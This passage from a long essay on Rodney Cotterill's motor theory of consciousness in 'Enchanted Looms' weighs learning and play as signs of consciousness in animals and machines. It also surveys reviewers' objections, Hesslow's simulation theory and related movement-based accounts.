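But a machine can learn from a "pain" signal without any obvious need to feel pain. Proudfoot (2017) describes Alan Turing's design for a P-type machine, which starts with an incomplete program. A signal called "pain" cancels tentative lines of code, and one called "pleasure" makes them permanent. CyberChild's pain signals have more elaborate causes and effects, but their effect on its behavior wouldn't show that it feels pain.

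The honeybee is another problem for Cotterill, who considers it an automaton. He says that animals without consciousness never expand their repertoire of movements during their lives. But in the laboratory, a bee that repeatedly gets sugar after a scent will start to stick out its tongue in response to the scent alone, which looks very much like a new reflex. Cotterill has to say either that bees are conscious or that a new reflex requires something more than this.

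Cotterill suggests that play may be the best sign of consciousness in animals. He guesses that all mammals play and are conscious, and he jokes that "a zombie wouldn't be caught dead" doing anything so seemingly useless. But he also explains that young animals learn new tricks through play, by challenging their surroundings and seeing what happens. A zombie that needed to learn would have the same reason to play. Bees pose a problem here too, because Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues reported in 2022 that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls for no reward.

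A program that Deepak Pathak and colleagues built in 2017 does well on both of Cotterill's signs. It played the video game Super Mario Bros. without any reward for points or progress. It was designed to seek out situations in which its actions had results it hadn't predicted, and to ignore changes on the screen that had nothing to do with it. It got about 30 per cent of the way through the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies. So it picked up new skills during its lifetime, did something rather like playing, and drew a version of Cotterill's distinction between what it could and couldn't control. Nothing about it suggests that it felt anything, and the rule its designers gave it explains why it explored.

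Cotterill could reply that this program doesn't run its movements through in imagination, but other machines do something like that. Gamez describes a simulated wheeled robot from 2005 in which one part of the network steered and another predicted the next sensor readings. When the researchers fed these predictions to the steering part in place of real input, the robot drove in much the same way as before. It doesn't meet all of Cotterill's conditions either, because an evolutionary algorithm had set its connections in advance, so it hadn't learned the skill in its lifetime. Still, it would be surprising if combining these two machines were enough to produce feeling.

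Learning and play may be better evidence of consciousness in animals than in computers. A puppy has a brain much like ours, which gives us an independent reason to think that it feels something. It would have been more informative to run two versions of CyberChild, one without the efference copy connections, and see whether only the intact one learned new cries. That could have shown whether the loop is needed for the kind of learning that Cotterill attributes to consciousness, though not whether the learning felt like anything.

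### Present AI systems

Cotterill died before today's AI systems existed, so we can only infer how his theory applies to them. A chatbot built on a language model takes in each word it has just produced, which is a kind of loop. But it has no body to coordinate, and conversations don't normally change its connection strengths, so it keeps little of what it learns in them unless its makers add a separate memory. On Cotterill's theory it probably isn't conscious, however well it talks. A robot that keeps learning and predicts the results of its own movements comes closer to meeting the theory's requirements. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues include agency and embodiment in their list of indicators of AI consciousness, published in 2023 and developed further in 2025. They count a system as embodied, roughly, if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses the model in perception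 or control. This is close to Cotterill's efference copy, and a system with a virtual body could have it. Anil Seth, who defended biological naturalism in 2025, thinks consciousness more likely depends on being alive. If he is right, CyberChild's hunger was only a number, and a more capable robot would be no closer to feeling hungry unless it had to keep itself alive in something like the way cells do.

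## How did reviewers judge the book, and what became of its theory?

Most reviewers thought *Enchanted Looms* was better as a guide to the brain than as an explanation of consciousness. Its theory never attracted many followers, but several researchers have defended similar ideas about movement and the mind, and at least one of them started before the book came out.

### A good survey

In its longer description, the publisher predicts that the book will change our view of consciousness forever, and says Cotterill argues that "an explanation of consciousness is now at hand". But John Mueller, the Calgary psychologist, concluded that we still don't know what consciousness is and hardly have a clear definition of it. He nevertheless recommended the book to people who had followed brain research from outside the field, though he thought specialists would probably find it incomplete or dated.

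The publisher also collected some praise, which the bookseller NHBS reprints. In *Trends in Neurosciences*, the Cambridge neurophysiologist Roger Carpenter admired Cotterill's prose and his humility in a field "dominated by egotistical dogmatists". No reviewer says in the quoted lines that the theory is true, which is notable because publishers choose the most favourable lines they can find.

Igor Aleksander was more sympathetic to the theory. In *A loopy model of mind* (2000), his review for Times Higher Education, he wrote that Cotterill shows how some major pieces of the puzzle could fit together. He particularly liked the engineering, and thought Cotterill understood what keeps complex loops stable. If a loop strengthens its signals on every pass, it will run out of control, like a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, and if it weakens them, they will soon die out. Anyone who thinks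 consciousness is a sustained state of a loop has to explain how the brain avoids both.

But he also thought such models were hard to test, because researchers have to match brain activity to people's reports, which are heavily filtered versions of what they feel. He joked that no measurement could yet distinguish the brain of someone who likes Jeffrey Archer's novels from that of someone who doesn't. Measurement has improved a great deal since then. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories people were hearing or silently telling themselves. Filtering is still a problem, though, because researchers check this kind of decoding against what people heard or say they imagined.

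Besides the quantum theory that Penrose developed with Stuart Hameroff, Aleksander wanted Cotterill to discuss two other rival accounts, Susan Greenfield's theory of consciousness and Steven Pinker's account of mind and language. Greenfield holds that consciousness comes in degrees, depending on how many neurons join in a temporary assembly. Her view would have been a useful comparison because it treats the size of the assembly as more important than whether it includes the areas that plan movement. Pinker suspects that humans may be unable to understand why experience exists, so discussing his account would have made Cotterill face a problem that Amini accused him of avoiding.

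Academic journals reviewed the book too. *Consciousness in the loops* (2000), in *Metascience*, begins with the point that researchers disagree even about what a theory of consciousness should explain. Robert Wilson (2001) reviewed it for *Minds and Machines*, and Gabriel Kreiman, of Christof Koch's laboratory at Caltech, published a review the same year.

### Amini's objections

Amini, a philosopher, declined to judge the neuroscience, which he said was outside his competence. He concentrated on concepts, evolution and two philosophical positions that he thought Cotterill had neglected.

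He thinks Cotterill's account of concepts commits what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the inductivist fallacy. A child who learns what a dog is by guessing that dogs are the furry things that bark must already be able to think about fur and barking. Fodor argued that all concept learning is like this, and that since we can't test a guess unless we can already express it, learning never lets us think anything really new.

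This argument works best against people who believe that learning consists of making guesses, since an associative network learns by adjusting its connections instead. Fodor could reply that someone still has to supply the features the network works with, so its new concepts are only combinations of old ones. But in 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a large network on nothing but the pixels of ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats. We could insist that a system that registers pixels already has the means to represent a cat, but that makes Fodor's claim much less surprising. Still, a unit that responds to cats is not a concept of a cat, and Cotterill's few remarks about abstraction don't explain what else is needed.

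Amini's objection about evolution draws on the biologist Richard Lewontin. Cotterill assumes that natural selection shaped our cognitive abilities, but Lewontin argued that we can't measure how much those abilities helped our ancestors reproduce. Perhaps brains grew larger for some other reason and cognition was a by-product.

This looks too pessimistic as a general claim about cognition. Wild mountain chickadees hide seeds and have to find them again in winter. Benjamin Sonnenberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that young birds that did better on tests of spatial memory were more likely to survive their first winter. Anyone who holds the by-product idea also has to explain why a large brain would be worth having if it didn't improve behavior, since ours uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Amini adds, correctly, that selection doesn't work for the good of the species, but by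 his own account Cotterill was talking about the survival of the individual organism.

The objection is more serious when limited to consciousness. A chickadee benefits from remembering where its seeds are, whether or not remembering feels like anything. If consciousness is identical to the activity of Cotterill's loop, then selection for the loop was also selection for consciousness. But the loop's usefulness is no evidence that they are identical, because the loop would have been just as useful if they weren't.

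Amini's other two objections concern Cotterill's fellow naturalists. Eliminativists agree with Cotterill that neuroscience will explain mental life, but they think the idea of consciousness is too confused to survive in the explanation. Amini finds Cotterill's silence about them conspicuous. The omission matters because Cotterill begins with a list of features that consciousness is supposed to have, and eliminativists would question that list. For example, if experience is less unified than it seems, a theory that derives its unity from the muscles explains a degree of unity that doesn't exist. And if "conscious" doesn't pick out anything definite in us, there may be no fact about whether a computer is conscious.

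Colin McGinn accepts that consciousness is natural but thinks human minds can't understand how the brain produces it. We know our experiences by introspection and the brain by observation, and he argues that neither can reveal what connects them. Amini says Cotterill ignores this position, which is a little unfair, since Amini then reports that Cotterill discusses it and agrees that "certain things are beyond us" (p. 402). Amini's real complaint is that Cotterill never says why consciousness isn't one of those things.

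It would be hard for him to show that we can understand consciousness, because the best evidence would be a theory that explains it, and nobody had one. But Amini claims only that consciousness could be beyond our understanding. That possibility is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces that an explanation is at hand, but not to stop looking for one.

In his 2004 essay, Amini also asks, as Chalmers would, why some neural firings feel like the taste of avocados and others feel like nothing. He compares the book to a row of stepping stones on which readers must sometimes make a "fairly acrobatic leap". Most other theories of consciousness require the same leap, so this doesn't show that Cotterill's is worse.

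### Hesslow's simulation theory

Cotterill thought it "high time we resuscitated the old motor theory" (p. 338), and Amini names as an ally the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, who calls thinking "the evolutionary internalisation of movement". Llinás's favourite example is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva with a brain of about 300 neurons. After a day or two it attaches itself to a surface for life, and then absorbs much of the brain. The example suggests that brains are for moving, but it doesn't show whether consciousness consists in planning movement. Eyes are also useful mainly to animals that move, and that doesn't make seeing a kind of movement.

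The Swedish neurophysiologist Germund Hesslow has developed the idea in more detail. He first published his simulation theory in 1994, so he can't have taken it from *Enchanted Looms*. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (2012), he traces the idea to David Hume and the Victorian philosopher Alexander Bain. He says too many modern authors have had similar ideas for him to credit them all, and his examples don't include Cotterill.

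The theory assumes that the brain can prepare an action and then suppress it, that it can activate its own sensory areas much as real sights and sounds do, and that preparing an action tends to evoke the sensations the action would probably cause. Together these allow long chains of thought. For example, you imagine opening the fridge, which evokes the sight of an empty shelf, which makes you imagine walking to the shop, and so on until something interrupts you.

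A 1949 experiment with rats shows what such a mechanism could do. Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman let rats find food at both ends of a T-shaped maze, one dark and one light. They then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats went to the light end, although turning towards the dark end had never harmed them. According to the simulation theory, a rat that begins to turn towards the dark end anticipates the sight of it, becomes afraid and stops.

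Hesslow has good evidence for the first two assumptions. Brain scans show that imagining a movement activates the premotor and supplementary motor areas, and that imagining a face or a house produces patterns of activity like those produced by seeing one. He admits that there is little direct evidence for the third, but some of the indirect evidence is neat. People predicted more accurately how far they could tilt a glass before the water spilled if they imagined tilting it themselves. This suggests that we can learn something new by planning a movement. But tilting a glass is itself a movement, and the same effect in abstract thought, such as thinking about inflation, would be more impressive.

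Hesslow's theory can explain abstract thought more easily than Cotterill's. He says that general plans, like detailed commands, can evoke sensations, so someone who imagines going to Paris can picture the Eiffel Tower at once, without rehearsing the walk to the station. Cotterill's claim that thought simulates muscular movements is harder to apply here, because no particular movements correspond to going to Paris.

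One of Hesslow's cases is also awkward for Cotterill's account of the veto. A patient with damage to the parietal cortex on both sides, towards the back of the brain, tried only to imagine moving a hand, but the hand moved without the patient realising. This supports both men's view that an imagined movement is a real one held back. But Cotterill attributes this restraint to the anterior cingulate, and in this patient it failed after damage elsewhere. This is only one case, though, and the anterior cingulate may need information from the parietal cortex to hold movements back.

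The two theories also have different starting points. Hesslow's starts with a situation that prompts a response, which changes the situation and so prompts another response. By 2000 Cotterill had come to think that this sort of account starts in the wrong place because, as he argued in *Did Consciousness Evolve from Self-Paced Probing of the Environment*, a reflex needs a nervous system, whereas single-celled organisms probe their surroundings without one.

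That argument is hasty. A bacterium that changes course when food becomes scarcer is responding to a stimulus, whether or not we call that a reflex. And once an animal is moving, its movements bring new sensations, which can prompt further movements, so it doesn't matter much which we count as first.

Spontaneous movement matters more when an animal is learning. A rat can anticipate what lies to the left only if it has gone left before or has had a similar experience. If animals moved only when prompted, they would learn only about the movements their surroundings called for. Babies kick and babble without any obvious prompting, and so discover the results of a much wider range of movements. Cotterill therefore seems right that spontaneous movement supplies much of the material for later simulation. Hesslow could agree without giving up any of his three assumptions.

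### Other theories based on movement

Several later theories resemble Cotterill's, but the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them, since the motor theory was already old when he adopted it.

Ezequiel Morsella's passive frame theory has the most in common with Cotterill's explanation of unity. Morsella points out that the brain resolves many conflicts without our noticing. When we watch a ventriloquist, we see and hear conflicting cues about where the voice is coming from, but we experience only the result. But someone carrying a very hot dish feels the urge both to drop it and to hold on. Morsella argues that these urges compete for the same skeletal muscles, and that consciousness allows the systems behind them to jointly influence what those muscles do.

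This improves on Cotterill's bottleneck because it predicts which conflicts we will be conscious of. But Morsella thinks the planning of movements is largely unconscious. We are aware of the heat and of the table where we want to put the dish, but hardly at all of the commands to our fingers. If that is right, consciousness serves the regions that direct the muscles but is not located in them. In *A new motor approach to consciousness*, Graziano and Morsella (2020) connect this kind of approach with the simulation of future behavior, which was already central to *Enchanted Looms*.

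Even Prinz, who rejects the claim that perception needs motor responses, gives action an important role. He thinks we are conscious of what we attend to at a middle level of perception, where the brain represents whole objects from a particular point of view. A hiker who recognises a bear also needs to know how near it is and which way it is facing, and the middle level provides that information. Prinz also suggests, as a "highly speculative proposal", that sights and sounds belong to one experience because a single centre of agency can act on all of them. He cites people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, who seem to have two streams of consciousness and no common centre of control. His proposal is close to Cotterill's view of unity, but it avoids the difficulty about muscles that can do several things at once.

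Giorgio Vallortigara proposed in 2021 that efference copies are a key mechanism of consciousness. He likes to illustrate them with an experiment that Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published in 1950. They turned a fly's head upside down and fixed it there, which reversed the movement it saw whenever it turned. The fly then circled, apparently because each turn produced the opposite of the input it expected and its corrections increased the error. Like Cotterill, Vallortigara thinks that feeling arose from the need to separate self-caused input from other input. But flies plainly make this separation, so Vallortigara takes seriously the possibility that insects have feelings, which Cotterill denies.

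Tickling raises a problem for both of them. As Hesslow notes, the brain responds less strongly to a touch when people tickle themselves than when someone else does it. If feeling comes from monitoring the results of our own actions, we might expect sensations we cause ourselves to be especially vivid. Cotterill could answer that we notice feedback mainly when it differs from what the brain predicted. That is plausible, but then feeling would depend largely on surprise, and a sound we had no part in making can also surprise us.

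Research on anaesthesia has given some support to the idea of a return path. In 2013 UnCheol Lee, George Mashour and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of surgical patients who received ketamine, propofol or sevoflurane. These drugs act on the brain in different ways, but with all three, the influence of the frontal areas on the parietal areas declined as patients became unresponsive, while the influence in the other direction was better preserved. Cotterill's loop would presumably fail if signals stopped returning from the front of the brain. However, the recordings don't show whether the weakened signals had anything to do with movement, and other theories also give signals returning towards the sensory areas an important role. Ketamine can also cause vivid dreams in unresponsive people, so patients may still be conscious when these signals weaken.

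Prinz cites the book, though mainly for its use of the kitten experiment. ModelDB, a database of computer models of the nervous system, records that Murray Shanahan cited it in a 2008 paper on how signals in the cortex compete to be broadcast widely. But a 2022 review by Anil Seth and Tim Bayne left Cotterill's theory out of its list of 22 theories of consciousness, which included Prinz's theory and a sensorimotor theory by Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë.
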